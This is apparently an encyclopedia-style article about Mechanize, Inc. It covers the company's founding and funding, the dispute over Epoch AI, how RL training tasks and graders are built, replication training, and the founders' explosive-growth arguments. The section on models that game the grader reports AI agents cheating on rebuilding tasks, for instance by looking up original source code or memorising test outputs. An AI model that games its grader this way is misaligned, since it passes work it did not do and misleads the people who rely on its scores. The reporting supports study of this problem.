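# Mechanize, Inc., the startup that aims to automate all work

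## The founding of Mechanize, its funders and the dispute over Epoch AI

Mechanize, Inc. is a San Francisco company that builds simulated work tasks and sells them to AI laboratories, which use them to train and test their models. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil announced it on 17 April 2025. The company does not train models and plans no consumer products for the foreseeable future. Mechanize says it currently focuses on software engineering and aims in the long term to automate all valuable work in the economy. The three founders came from Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that studies trends in AI. Many people who worry about the dangers of AI had thought Epoch was on their side, so the launch started a dispute about Epoch as well as the company.

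Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by scoring its attempts at tasks and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. The environment is the simulated setting in which the model works, such as a code repository or a copy of an office program, and the actions it can take there. Each task in an environment consists of an instruction and a grader, which scores the attempt without a human, either by running tests or by having another model apply a marking scheme. For example, the environment might hold the code of an online shop, and the instruction might be to fix a bug that subtracts a discount twice. The model reads the files, edits some of them and stops. The grader then runs tests to check that the total is correct and the rest of the shop still works. Over many attempts, the training algorithm adjusts the model to make the choices that led to a pass more likely. A laboratory that only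 wants to test the model records the score and leaves the model unchanged. Dina (2026) writes in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* that Mechanize began with software because programs can grade code, and regards the grading as the company's actual product.

### The founders and the launch

Besiroglu co-founded Epoch in 2022. Its researchers collect data on AI, such as how much computing power goes into training, and use them to forecast how the technology will develop. Epoch says its job is to "scrutinize the driving forces behind AI" and forecast the effects on the economy and society (quoted in Dyos, 2025, *A tech founder is getting skewered online*). Most of its money came from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out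 how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them consider the risks of AI one of the most important problems to work on.

Barnett was a staff researcher at Epoch, and Erdil was also a researcher there. Barnett had earlier worked as a data scientist at the forecasting site Metaculus and as a script writer for Rational Animations, a YouTube channel that often covers AI risk, according to the job site Welcome to the Jungle. He had already left Epoch by the time of the announcement, while Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay "for another month or so", Erdil wrote in a post that Dyos cites. Besiroglu became Mechanize's chief executive.

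In their launch statement, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) described a startup that would supply the environments, benchmarks and training data for "the full automation of the economy". They wanted to simulate everything people do at work, including completing long assignments with no clear criteria for success, coordinating with colleagues, and changing plans when something goes wrong. They wrote that AI models at the time were too unreliable for this and could not carry out long plans "without going off the rails". They estimated the size of the market from the roughly $18 trillion a year that American workers earn.

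Besiroglu said the company's immediate focus was white-collar work, which needs no robots. The first target was software development, according to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*.

The founders did not disclose how much money they had raised. The backers on Mechanize's own list are:

- Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, and his investing partner Daniel Gross
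- Patrick Collison, the chief executive of the payments company Stripe
- Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviewed Besiroglu and Erdil around the time of the launch
- Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher at Anthropic
- Marcus Abramovitch, who defended his investment to worried effective altruists

Copies of the April 2025 announcement, including the one reproduced in *You Better Mechanize* in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, also list Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist. In mid-2026, Dean's name did not appear in either the launch statement or the company description on Mechanize's site.

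### The 2026 funding round and the deal with Google

A year after its launch, Mechanize announced on LinkedIn that it had raised $9.1 million at a $500 million valuation. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates*, a company news aggregator, dates the announcement to 24 April 2026 and gives the valuation as post-money, meaning it includes the new cash. The investors therefore bought about 1.8% of the company.

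Accounts differ on who invested in the round. Distill Intelligence names Marco Mascorro, a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, and the AI researcher Devendra Chaplot. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) names investors including Friedman, Collison and Patel. All three had backed the company at its launch, so the reporter may have merged two lists, or they may have invested again. A Chinese article, 凤凰网's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026), lists D'Angelo as an investor alongside the earlier backers but doesn't say who invested in which round. This fits Distill Intelligence's account somewhat better.

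The sale of such a small stake is a weak guide to what a buyer would pay for the whole company. Better evidence came in August 2026, when Business Insider, citing four people familiar with the talks, reported that Google was negotiating a deal worth more than $1.5 billion. That was three times the April valuation, even though Google would not acquire the company. According to Dina, Google would hire some of Mechanize's staff, who numbered about 35 at the time, and take a non-exclusive licence to its technology. 凤凰网 adds that Mechanize would continue to exist and keep ownership of what it had built. Google probably wanted the deal because its coding agents had a reputation for trailing those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

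Google had completed the deal by 12 September 2026, according to 新浪网's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), which relays another Business Insider report. Besiroglu had been at Google DeepMind since August, and more than ten Mechanize engineers had reportedly moved there too. Guive Assadi took over as chief executive of Mechanize, which expects to continue its other business. 新浪网 says the company has lost its founding team but names only Besiroglu among those who left, so it is less clear where Barnett and Erdil are now. It gives no final price, only the $1.5 billion from the earlier talks. Such deals, which the industry calls acqui-hires, let a large company take on people and technology without the antitrust review that a formal merger would bring.

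If the August headcount was right, Mechanize lost about a third of its staff, possibly more. Its commercial record is hard to judge from outside, because the company describes its customers only as "the leading AI labs" and gives no revenue figure on its site. Google's willingness to negotiate at that price is decent evidence that it valued the team and its methods, but much weaker evidence about Mechanize's sales.

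### Was Epoch a safety organisation?

Dyos reports that Holly Elmore answered Besiroglu's announcement with "You are a traitor". Elmore directs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, was gentler and wrote of "huge respect" for the founders' work at Epoch and sadness at what they were doing now. Much of the argument that followed was about whether there had been an earlier allegiance to betray.

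Many people thought Epoch was an AI safety organization. Thezvi calls it an "AI Safety organization" in passing, as if nobody would dispute it. Epoch had appealed to effective altruists for donations in early 2023 and was still advertising jobs to them in December 2024. Readers of those appeals could reasonably have assumed that its staff broadly shared their worries about AI.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, went further and argued that the people at Epoch had "clearly communicated safety priorities online". His evidence was a sentence that Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, had written three months earlier, in January 2025, saying that he personally took AI risks seriously and thought them worth investigating and preparing for. This is weak evidence against Mechanize. Sevilla was not one of its founders and stayed at Epoch, so his words cannot show what Barnett, Besiroglu or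 Erdil had led anyone to believe. Sevilla also wrote that month that slowing down AI development was a mistake, which is compatible with taking its risks seriously.

Tao Lin, who had talked with all three founders over several years, remembered them differently. Lin wrote that they had discussed safety in good faith but "never came off as anti-acceleration or significantly pro-safety", and did not feel betrayed. The founders' public record is consistent with Lin's account. Barnett and Erdil had recorded a long debate about the future of AI in which both were openly dismissive of the usual arguments for catastrophe. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, at first counted the founders as members of the safety community. After Besiroglu disputed this, Ngo conceded that they were a less central example than he had suggested, but maintained that they had benefited from engaging with that community.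 Ngo's revised complaint is probably the fairest, since it could be true even if nobody lied.

Sevilla said he helped start Epoch to gather evidence on AI and its risks, and became more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. He said he had tried to be open about this, although he had changed his mind often and reporting every change took time. He distinguished his opinions from those of his staff, who disagree among themselves, and said their disagreement was useful for working out what will happen. He pointed out that *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, two widely read forecasts of very fast AI progress, rely heavily on Epoch's work even though he does not share their outlook.

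On this evidence, Epoch was a research institute that existed partly because of AI risk. None of its critics produced a promise by Epoch to slow AI down, but it drew money and recruits from people who would have cared a good deal whether it had made one.

### Did safety money help to speed up AI?

Open Philanthropy did not fund Mechanize and does not appear on any version of the investor list. A claim that it was a funder circulated, but its author withdrew it. However, money that went to Epoch may have helped Mechanize indirectly, through the salaries, skills and reputations of the people who then left. Ben Landau-Taylor joked about this suspicion, describing a neighbour whose AI safety charities keep getting eaten by AI startups and who goes back to Open Philanthropy each time for a new one.

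In February 2023 Epoch was raising funds to last until September 2025. The more careful version of the worry is that donors may have given on one understanding of what Epoch was for, and Epoch may have spent the last of their money after its director had come to think differently. One critic compared this to a progressive campaign group that turns moderate but keeps spending progressives' donations, and suggested that such a group perhaps ought to offer unspent money back. The critic granted that Epoch's shift was smaller and that its donors had arguably received the forecasts and data they paid for.

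That concession seems to matter most. Epoch published its research, and people of every opinion used it. The remaining complaint is that a research grant also trains researchers, who can then work on something the funder dislikes. That is true of nearly any grant for technical work on AI. A funder who wanted to prevent it would have had to ask about the staff's opinions beforehand, and Barnett had not hidden his.

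### Epoch's benchmarks and its staff's time

A more ordinary conflict of interest would arise if Mechanize had taken something that belonged to Epoch. Habryka wondered whether the new company would have to pay Epoch to use its benchmarks. Another critic presumed that Mechanize would build on Epoch's evaluations. A third, whom Dyos quotes, took the launch as "approximate confirmation" that Epoch's research had been contributing to frontier AI capabilities work.

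None of them offered evidence of a transfer. Sevilla's replies that month addressed his own views and Epoch's purpose, but not payment or terms. Epoch did not immediately comment when Fortune asked about the launch. Mechanize's later products also make it less likely that direct copying was important, since a set of difficult mathematics questions is of little use for building a working codebase with a grader attached. The founders' knowledge of how to measure models and of what the laboratories lacked must have been more useful, and people normally take that sort of knowledge with them when they change jobs.

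When Mechanize was announced, it already had investors, and two of its three founders still worked at Epoch. At least some of the planning and fund-raising therefore overlapped with their employment there. Neither Mechanize nor Epoch explained in April 2025 whether the two did this work in their own time, or what Epoch knew or had agreed to.

### Did Epoch endorse the company?

Epoch reposted the launch announcement from its own account and wished the departing founders luck, which critics read as tacit approval. The post would have meant little without the director's open agreement with part of the founders' outlook, since employers often wish departing colleagues well.

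Sevilla wrote that on balance he supported faster AI development, so that people could benefit sooner. He was not very worried about a violent AI takeover, but he was concerned about the concentration of power and about gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them. He also said that he "selfishly" wanted himself, his friends and his family to benefit, and that for some of his older relatives it could matter a great deal whether explosive growth, meaning growth many times faster than today's, came in ten years or in twenty. Hypothetically, he would refuse to wait 100 years to cut the risk that AI is ultimately bad for the world from 15% to 1%, because nearly everyone he knows would be dead by then. He would seriously consider the delay if it cut the risk by a factor of 100. He did not think the world actually faced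 this choice.

These remarks upset people more than the repost did. Critics objected that a person whose work affects how AI develops has a professional duty to be impartial, much as a legislator should not give extra weight to a bill's effect on their own mother. Sevilla's defenders answered that he could not speed up AI for his relatives alone. Any benefit to them would reach everyone now living, they argued, so his real position was that present people count for more than future ones, which many effective altruists also believe. Critics replied that the old gain more from faster AI than the young do, and that favouring the old is still partial. Much of this dispute would disappear if the two sides agreed about the size of the risk, because someone who thinks AI is likely to go well anyway has little reason to object to Sevilla's impatience.

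One commenter mistook Sevilla for a founder of Mechanize and later retracted the claim. Sevilla confirmed that he was not joining the company and would stay on as Epoch's director. He said he had turned down chances to join the major AI laboratories because he believed his work at Epoch did more good. Sevilla favoured faster AI in general, and Epoch's account was friendly to former colleagues. This does not amount to an institutional endorsement of Mechanize, but critics were understandably not reassured.

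### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

Epoch's critics were quick to suspect it partly because, a few months earlier, it had been late to disclose OpenAI's funding of a benchmark. In November 2024 Epoch published FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of original and very hard problems that it had commissioned from mathematicians. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of them, while earlier models had solved around 2%. Only then did Epoch disclose that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. In January 2025 Besiroglu, who was still at Epoch, said that its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and that it should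 have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors.

Epoch's standing as a neutral judge suffered because OpenAI had paid for the test, seen most of the answers and then announced a record score on it, although nobody showed that OpenAI had trained on the problems. Epoch responded by preparing a set of problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. It also promised to tell contributors about industry sponsors and access to data from the start of future projects. That promise covers who pays for Epoch's work and who sees it, so it would not have applied to three researchers who left to start a company.

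## What Mechanize builds and its argument about training data

Unlike a FrontierMath problem, most of a software engineer's work doesn't have one right answer that a program can check, so Mechanize spends much of its effort finding fair ways to score it. The company compares a task to the take-home assessment an employer gives a job applicant, except that the applicant is a coding agent, a model that reads files, runs commands and edits code on its own.

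### How an engineer makes a task

According to Mechanize's description of the job, one engineer owns each task from the first idea to delivery. The engineer looks for something current models do badly and builds a task around it. Ideally the task is hard for several reasons at once. In one example, the agent has to question a simulated stakeholder at length to track down a subtle display fault. In another, the agent has to test a recently added feature and report any problems. New staff tend to underestimate the models, so the company advises them to make their first idea ten times harder.

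The engineer has to write the instruction and the grader together, because each limits the other. Mechanize's engineers grade with a mix of ordinary software tests and a model that follows a marking scheme. The tests are reliable, but they can only check details that the instruction specifies, so relying on them leads to instructions that prescribe too much. The model can judge solutions that take an unexpected form, but it may score the same work differently on different readings.

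Quality checks take the most time. The first version of a grader is usually unfair, incomplete, inconsistent or wrong. The engineer has leading models attempt the task many times, studies the transcripts with the help of other agents, fixes the grader and repeats the process. Each task also needs a report showing that the models fail because they lack an ability, not because the engineer made a mistake.

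Mechanize gives examples of fair and unfair reasons to mark an agent down. It is fair to penalise an agent for resolving an ambiguity in a way its users would have rejected, when it should have asked, or for writing fixed text into the pages of an application built for several languages. It is unfair to expect a particular parameter name that the agent had no way of knowing. In another unfair case, an agent was told to push its work to the main branch. It made its own copy of the repository and pushed to the main branch there, but the grader checked only the original and gave it zero. Such a grading error would do more harm in training than in testing, because the training algorithm would steer the model away from a reasonable reading of the instruction.

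A task can also be too hard to be useful. RL works by comparing attempts at the same task, so if every attempt fails, the model has nothing to learn from. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment companies and AI laboratories for Epoch AI's newsletter, heard that buyers often want a success rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Once a model passes about 70% of the time, a laboratory might drop the task for harder ones. Tasks therefore go out of date as models improve, which benefits companies that sell new ones.

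### What a task costs

A typical task takes an engineer about a week. Mechanize advertises salaries of $300,000 to $400,000 for its software engineers, so a task costs roughly $6,000 to $8,000 in salary alone. Equity, bonuses and computing for the trial attempts add to that. Barber and Denain's interviewees put the usual price of a task at $200 to $2,000. One said $20,000 was possible but rare, and the figure came up for especially complex software tasks.

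Mechanize doesn't publish its prices, but it would lose money if it sold a typical task once at the usual price. It must charge more than most suppliers, sell the same task to several laboratories, or both. At $2,000 a copy, it would need three or four buyers just to cover the engineer's salary. Two founders of environment companies told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost about four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones.

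The founders had argued in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) that expensive tasks were worth buying. They compared the price of a task with the cost of the computing that a laboratory spends on it. They based that cost on the price of output from Grok 4, which then sold for $15 per million tokens, the small chunks of text that models produce. They used the sale price because a laboratory that uses its computers for training gives up the chance to sell that output.

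Attempts at the hardest RL tasks ran to about 100,000 tokens in August 2025. Transcripts were growing fivefold a year, so the founders projected 500,000 tokens a year later. They assumed that a model would attempt each task 64 times per training run, as the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had done:

500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 attempts = $480

A laboratory typically reuses a task across several research and production runs. If it uses the task five times, the computing costs $2,400. The same calculation with 100,000-token attempts gives $480, the basis for Mechanize's figure of about $500 for August 2025. Mechanize concluded that nobody should spend $2,400 of computing on a $100 task, and predicted that laboratories would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year.

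The estimate is probably too high, because list prices include a markup. If the real cost of computing were a third of the list price, the total would fall to $800. The argument is a reason to avoid very cheap tasks, but it doesn't establish how much a laboratory should spend on tasks for each dollar of computing, or that the two sums should be about equal. Barber and Denain expected spending on computing to far exceed spending on environments. They cited a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development computing in 2026, and a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. Their interviews seem to date from around the start of 2026, before the founders' deadline. At that point, the prediction looked too high for an ordinary task and about right for the best software tasks.

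### Why the founders wanted more training data

In May 2025, coding agents did very well on narrow programming tests but still needed close supervision at work. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) attributed this to a shortage of the right data. They accepted that AI learns much less efficiently than the human brain, but thought that more and better data could make up for it. They argued that training GPT-4 on only the text available in 1980 would have failed for lack of data, even with enough computing power, and that automating software engineering in 2025 faced the same problem.

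Under their plan, a laboratory would first train a model on records of professionals doing the job, so that it would sometimes succeed and get useful scores. Reinforcement learning in realistic environments would then improve the model's performance as more computing was used. The environments of the time were crude. Most didn't let several agents work together, and a standard connection to Slack, the office chat program, had no search function.

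In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025), Mechanize's founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, compared reinforcement learning (RL) to language models before GPT-3. GPT-3, an OpenAI model trained on a huge and varied body of text, could pick up new tasks from a few examples and often beat models that specialists had tuned for a single task. The founders thought RL had not yet reached that stage, because training on a few narrow environments produced skills that failed in other settings. They expected training across thousands of varied environments to produce the same kind of general ability, and they estimated how much data this would take.

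The founders' estimate starts with DeepSeek-R1, which trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At an assumed five minutes each, a person would need 50,000 hours to solve them, or nearly six years without a break. The model's RL stage used about 6 × 10²³ computing operations. Laboratories already used about a thousand times as many for pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from text. If RL grew to match that, with the same number of attempts per task and passes through the data, the tasks would take a person about 6,000 years. The founders gave 10,000 years as the likely order of magnitude and compared it to the total human effort behind *Grand Theft Auto V* or Windows Server 2008.

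This is a rough estimate, as the founders said. It is proportional to the assumed five minutes, and a laboratory could instead use the extra computing to attempt each task more often. The comparison with big software projects also seems to mix units, since 6,000 years of nonstop work is about 25,000 working years of 2,000 hours each.

The comparison with GPT-3 is a bigger difficulty. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out that a model can learn from every token in pretraining, whereas in RL it may produce thousands or even millions of tokens before it gets a score. The same spending on computing may therefore produce much less learning in RL. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* is sceptical of the recurring promise that performance will jump once laboratories get good environments.

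### Replication training

It would be impractical for engineers to write 6,000 years of tasks by hand. If each task represented a 40-hour week of work, a laboratory would need over a million of them. At Mechanize's rate of one engineer-week per task, writing them would cost $7.5 billion to $10 billion in salaries and take a staff of 35 about 700 years. The founders' answer was replication training, in which a model rebuilds existing software.

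Each replication task consists of a detailed specification and a working original, which the model's version has to match exactly. If the original is a small program that encrypts files, for example, the grader can run both programs on the same thousand files and compare the results, so nobody has to judge the quality of the work. Software is also abundant, so the founders hoped it could supply RL with tasks as the internet had supplied pretraining with text. They suggested starting with simple tools that implement obscure encryption methods and moving on to websites, professional software and games. A large replication task would require a model to follow long instructions exactly, notice its own mistakes and keep working on a project that might take a person a month.

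The founders acknowledged that good tests still take a lot of engineering and that exact copying is unusual in everyday programming, although companies do it when they move old software to a new system. They doubted that replication training would be the last step towards full automation, since a model that builds complex software from a precise design might still be a poor manager or planner.

In the May essay, they had already listed some things that are hard to grade: whether an agent can serve a customer who doesn't quite know what they want, whether its code will be easy to maintain, and whether it avoids early decisions that are hard to undo. So they thought software engineering might be among the first white-collar jobs AI starts to automate and among the last it finishes automating.

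Replication training therefore doesn't fit well with the company's original aim. In the launch statement, Barnett and colleagues promised to simulate long assignments without clear criteria for success, but copying a program has very clear criteria. Most other jobs have no original to compare against. An environment founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but don't carry over as well to other abilities. Replication tasks are longer and more varied than mathematics problems, so they may do better, but Mechanize's founders gave no experimental evidence of this.

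### Experts, contractors and the growing market

Earlier AI models learned from simple labels and examples, often made by contractors paid a few dollars an hour. In *Sweatshop data is over*, Mechanize's founders Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) argued that models had now mastered the basics and needed full-time specialists, who would spend months building training environments from what they knew about a job. For example, an environment that teaches a model infrastructure engineering would have to test whether systems stay secure and keep running when parts of them fail.

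They supported this by comparing GPT-3 with AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. AlphaGo Zero used more computing power than GPT-3 but could only play Go, and they said the main difference was the training data. The comparison is a good argument for varied training data. It also somewhat weakens the case for relying on replication training, because the rules of Go provide a perfect grader and AlphaGo Zero's skill was still narrow.

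In the TIME article *Is 'Sweatshop Data' Really Over?*, Perrigo (2025) agreed that the big money had moved to expert data, but denied that low-paid work was disappearing. Milagros Miceli, who studies data workers at the Weizenbaum Institute, told Perrigo that the number of these workers was not falling: "Quite the opposite." Many had moved from labelling data or moderating content to checking whether AI models worked properly. Meta and TikTok still relied on thousands of contractors to remove harmful material.

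Perrigo's objection refutes the essay's title but does less to weaken its argument, which was about what the most advanced models need next. Content moderation isn't necessarily training data. Barber and Denain's findings challenge the founders' prediction about contractors more directly. They found that established data suppliers such as Mercor and Surge had started selling environments too, and that customers valued them because they could staff a project quickly. But interviewees complained that contractors were hard to motivate and check, which supports the founders' concern about quality. Laboratories were also building more environments themselves.

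The market for environments has grown. By the time of Barber and Denain's interviews, contracts were often worth six or seven figures a quarter, and demand was spreading from code and mathematics to office work such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. A replica of a website cost around $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a product like Slack. New companies were still entering in November 2026, when TrustList's *Reific* (2026) listed a start-up whose environments feed live data to an agent while it works. The founders were right that laboratories would want many more environments, but that demand doesn't show how well training on them works.

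### Models that game the grader

A model can learn to get a high score without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. A coding agent, for example, might search for a published solution or find the fix in a repository's later history. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. Models did this less than they had a year earlier, but buyers still worried about it, and one founder said a grader needed "many many iterations" to check against it.

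Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026), in *ProgramBench*, showed how common this can be when models rebuild software. They gave models a finished program and its documentation and asked them to write source code that behaved the same way. In one version, models had internet access and were told not to cheat, and nine AI judges reviewed each attempt. For the three stronger models, a majority of judges flagged cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks, mostly because the model had looked up the original source code. The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of these models' tasks, so the true rate could be quite different. The researchers cut off internet access for their main results.

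Having an exact original to compare against therefore doesn't remove the problem. A model can also wrap the old program in a new one, or memorise the right outputs for the tests it has seen. Epoch AI designed its benchmark MirrorCode to guard against both tricks by removing the original before scoring and keeping about a third of the tests hidden. In a trial where Epoch told agents to cheat, none succeeded. Careful engineering can make such a grader hard to fool, but it also raises the cost of replication training, which was attractive partly because it was cheap.

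### Rebuilding software in 2026

ProgramBench and MirrorCode test almost exactly the skill that the founders wanted to train. In May 2026, Yang and colleagues had nine models try to rebuild 200 programs, from small utilities to the video software FFmpeg. No model fully rebuilt any of them. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs.

The same model did much better on MirrorCode, which Epoch developed with the evaluation group METR. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions failed one of 2,001 tests. Clark (2026) quotes overall results in *Import AI 466* showing that models perfectly rebuilt 17 of the 25 programs at least once, while leading models from a year earlier would have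 scored about 30%. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led the benchmark with a 56% solve rate.

The difference between the benchmark results probably has a lot to do with whether models can check their work against the tests. On ProgramBench, Opus 4.7 never saw the tests. It spent an average of $3.81 per task and stopped after 93 steps, although it was allowed 1,000. On MirrorCode, a model can run the visible tests as often as it likes, and the score shows when the work is unfinished. The programs differ too, and models may have seen some of the original code in pretraining. Epoch found that models rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed on others that did, so memorisation is unlikely to explain most of the success.

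Hobbyists found much the same when they used AI to recover the source code of commercial games. Maurice Heumann spent three months having agents rebuild a first-person shooter. In *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, Heumann (2026) recounts that they covered about 80% of the game in the first month, and that it started up and loaded maps. The code was very readable but wrong, because the agents had invented some of the logic and left other parts out. The agent reviewing the work tended to believe the explanations the first agents had written in their comments. Any grader that relies on a model's judgement, including Mechanize's, could be misled in the same way.

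Heumann concluded that the agents needed to have each function automatically checked against the original. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* and reports that 83% of the functions matched the original byte for byte by October.

Later that month, the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced that it was closing. Its administrator said that rebuilding a moderately sized game used to take volunteers years, and that AI had broken the community side of the work (Koebler, 2026, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*). TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* gives much of the credit to the exact pass-or-fail check, which lets agents work for hours without a person grading them. It also credits better tools and the five or six years that volunteers had already put into some projects.

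These results support the founders' view that AI is unusually well suited to building software when it has an exact original to copy, but they don't show that replication training caused the improvement. Larger models, other kinds of coding practice and bigger budgets could all have contributed, and neither the benchmarks nor the hobbyists' accounts show what the laboratories trained on. Yang and colleagues note that their method for building test tasks could also produce training data, so any laboratory could have tried the idea without buying from Mechanize.

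There is even less evidence that the skill carries over to other work. Yang and colleagues found that models tended to put a whole program into one file with long functions, quite unlike the way people organise code. A grader that only compares behaviour would give such a program full marks, even if it were hard to maintain. A better test would train one copy of a model on replication tasks and another on something else, then compare them on different work. Reific came closer to this in November 2026, when it reported that training an open model on Reific's own environments raised the model's rate of complete solutions on unseen tasks from 25.6% to 39.5%, with no loss on general benchmarks. Mechanize's founders make a more ambitious claim, since they expect practice across enough environments to help with jobs that none of the environments cover.

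## The founders' case for automating all work

Mechanize's founders want models to do jobs far from software because most of the world's wages are earned outside it. In the launch statement, Barnett and colleagues wrote that workers earn $18 trillion a year in the United States and about $60 trillion worldwide, and called the market "absurdly large".

The wage bill is the most that employers could save by replacing everyone at today's level of production, not a forecast of revenue. If several suppliers offered AI workers, competition would push the price down towards the cost of computing, and employers and their customers would keep much of the saving. Mechanize would earn money from AI workers only indirectly, since it sells training tasks to the laboratories that would sell them. The founders expect an automated economy to grow far beyond today's, so AI could eventually do work worth more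 than $60 trillion a year, but that depends on a separate argument about growth.

### Ordinary jobs or AI scientists

The founders expect AI's largest benefits to come from automating ordinary labour, and Erdil and Barnett gave their reasons in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. The heads of the big AI laboratories tend to expect the largest benefits to come from research. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said that AI could cure all diseases, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has written that its effect on science may surpass everything else.

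Erdil and Barnett began with how much growth research has produced so far. By official estimates, privately funded research contributed about 0.2 percentage points of yearly US productivity growth between 1988 and 2022. They doubled that figure to include public research. Output per hour grew by 1.9% a year over the same period, so on that estimate research accounted for about a fifth of the growth. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. American employers also spend about 20 times as much on other labour as on research labour.

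They also thought a scientist's job would be unusually hard to automate. They reviewed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that six needed only abstract reasoning, including just one of the five most important. The others involved tasks such as preparing tissue samples, operating instruments and running studies. They argued that by the time AI could do all of that, it could do most other jobs too.

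AI research might be an exception, because AI that improves its own software could then improve it faster. Erdil and Barnett had estimated about a 50% chance of such runaway improvement if only researchers' effort mattered. They thought it less likely in practice, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. If effort and experiments substitute for each other as poorly as labour and capital do in American manufacturing, the runaway would stop before software became ten times more efficient. They admitted that nobody had a good estimate of how well the two substitute in AI research.

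*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* called Erdil and Barnett's thesis "big-if-true", since the usual story puts an intelligence explosion before an industrial one. The historical figures are a shaky guide because research contributed a fifth of growth when a small group of people did it, and AI could make that group enormous. Erdil and Barnett answered that even on generous assumptions, a 1% increase in research spending raises output by about 0.3%, against 0.6% for a 1% increase in labour. But 1% more research costs far less than 1% more labour, so on those figures the same money would raise output several times as much if spent on research.

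The founders' better argument is that most of the benefit of a discovery goes to people other than the company that made it, so companies have less incentive to buy AI scientists than the benefit to society would justify. That makes their forecast of where firms will use AI more convincing than their forecast of where it will do the most good.

Erdil and Barnett also expected several waves of automation to displace workers on a large scale before economic growth or medical progress sped up dramatically. This prediction would be wrong if AI transformed science while people still did most ordinary jobs.

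### What changes when labour can be manufactured

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, argued that AI able to replace workers across the economy could plausibly bring explosive growth, which they defined as at least 30% a year. A standard formula for output shows why:

Y = A K^a L^(1−a)

Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, and A is productivity, which rises with better technology. The exponent a is the weight of capital, about 0.3 by the paper's figures, which leaves 0.7 for labour. In the table, every quantity equals 1 today, technology stays fixed, and each worker is assumed to earn what one more worker would add to output.

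| Capital | Labour, human or AI | Output | Pay per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |

Today an economy can use part of its output to build more machines, but not more workers. Ten times as many machines with the same number of workers only doubles output, because most of the machines have nobody to run them. If companies could also build AI workers, ten times as many machines and workers would produce ten times the output, and the economy could reinvest that output to keep growing without running short of workers.

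Better technology would speed this up. Erdil and Besiroglu used an estimate implying that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25%. Doubling capital, labour and research together would then multiply output by about 2.5, so growth would get faster as the economy got bigger.

The argument also works without new technology if AI workers are cheap enough. The paper puts the price of an AI worker at about $15,000, based on a common estimate of how much computing a human brain does. At that price, an economy that saved and invested 20% of its output, as rich countries often have, would grow more than 30% a year. If the brain does ten times more computing, which is also a credible estimate, explosive growth looked unlikely at 2023 prices. The $15,000 excludes robots, but the price of computing was halving roughly every two and a half years.

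Even partial automation could have large effects. Suppose AI did 90% of tasks almost for free and people did the rest. Everyone could move to the remaining tenth, which would multiply its output by ten. In this example, the abundance of everything else would multiply total output by ten again, for a hundredfold gain. The gain would be only eightfold if a quarter of tasks stayed with people and scarce goods were harder to replace with plentiful ones.

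### Objections to explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu weighed nine objections. They rated four as very unlikely to prevent explosive growth: that research might prove harder than expected, that customers might insist on human providers, that earlier technologies such as electricity never sped growth up, and that the laws of physics limit production. The other five they rated as merely unlikely:

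- **Regulation.** Governments might restrict AI, but the authors expected something like nuclear arms control, which is real but leaky. England once banned the export of its new industrial machinery, and smugglers took it abroad anyway.
- **Scarce resources.** Land or energy could run short. The authors thought there was room for at least a hundredfold increase in output first.
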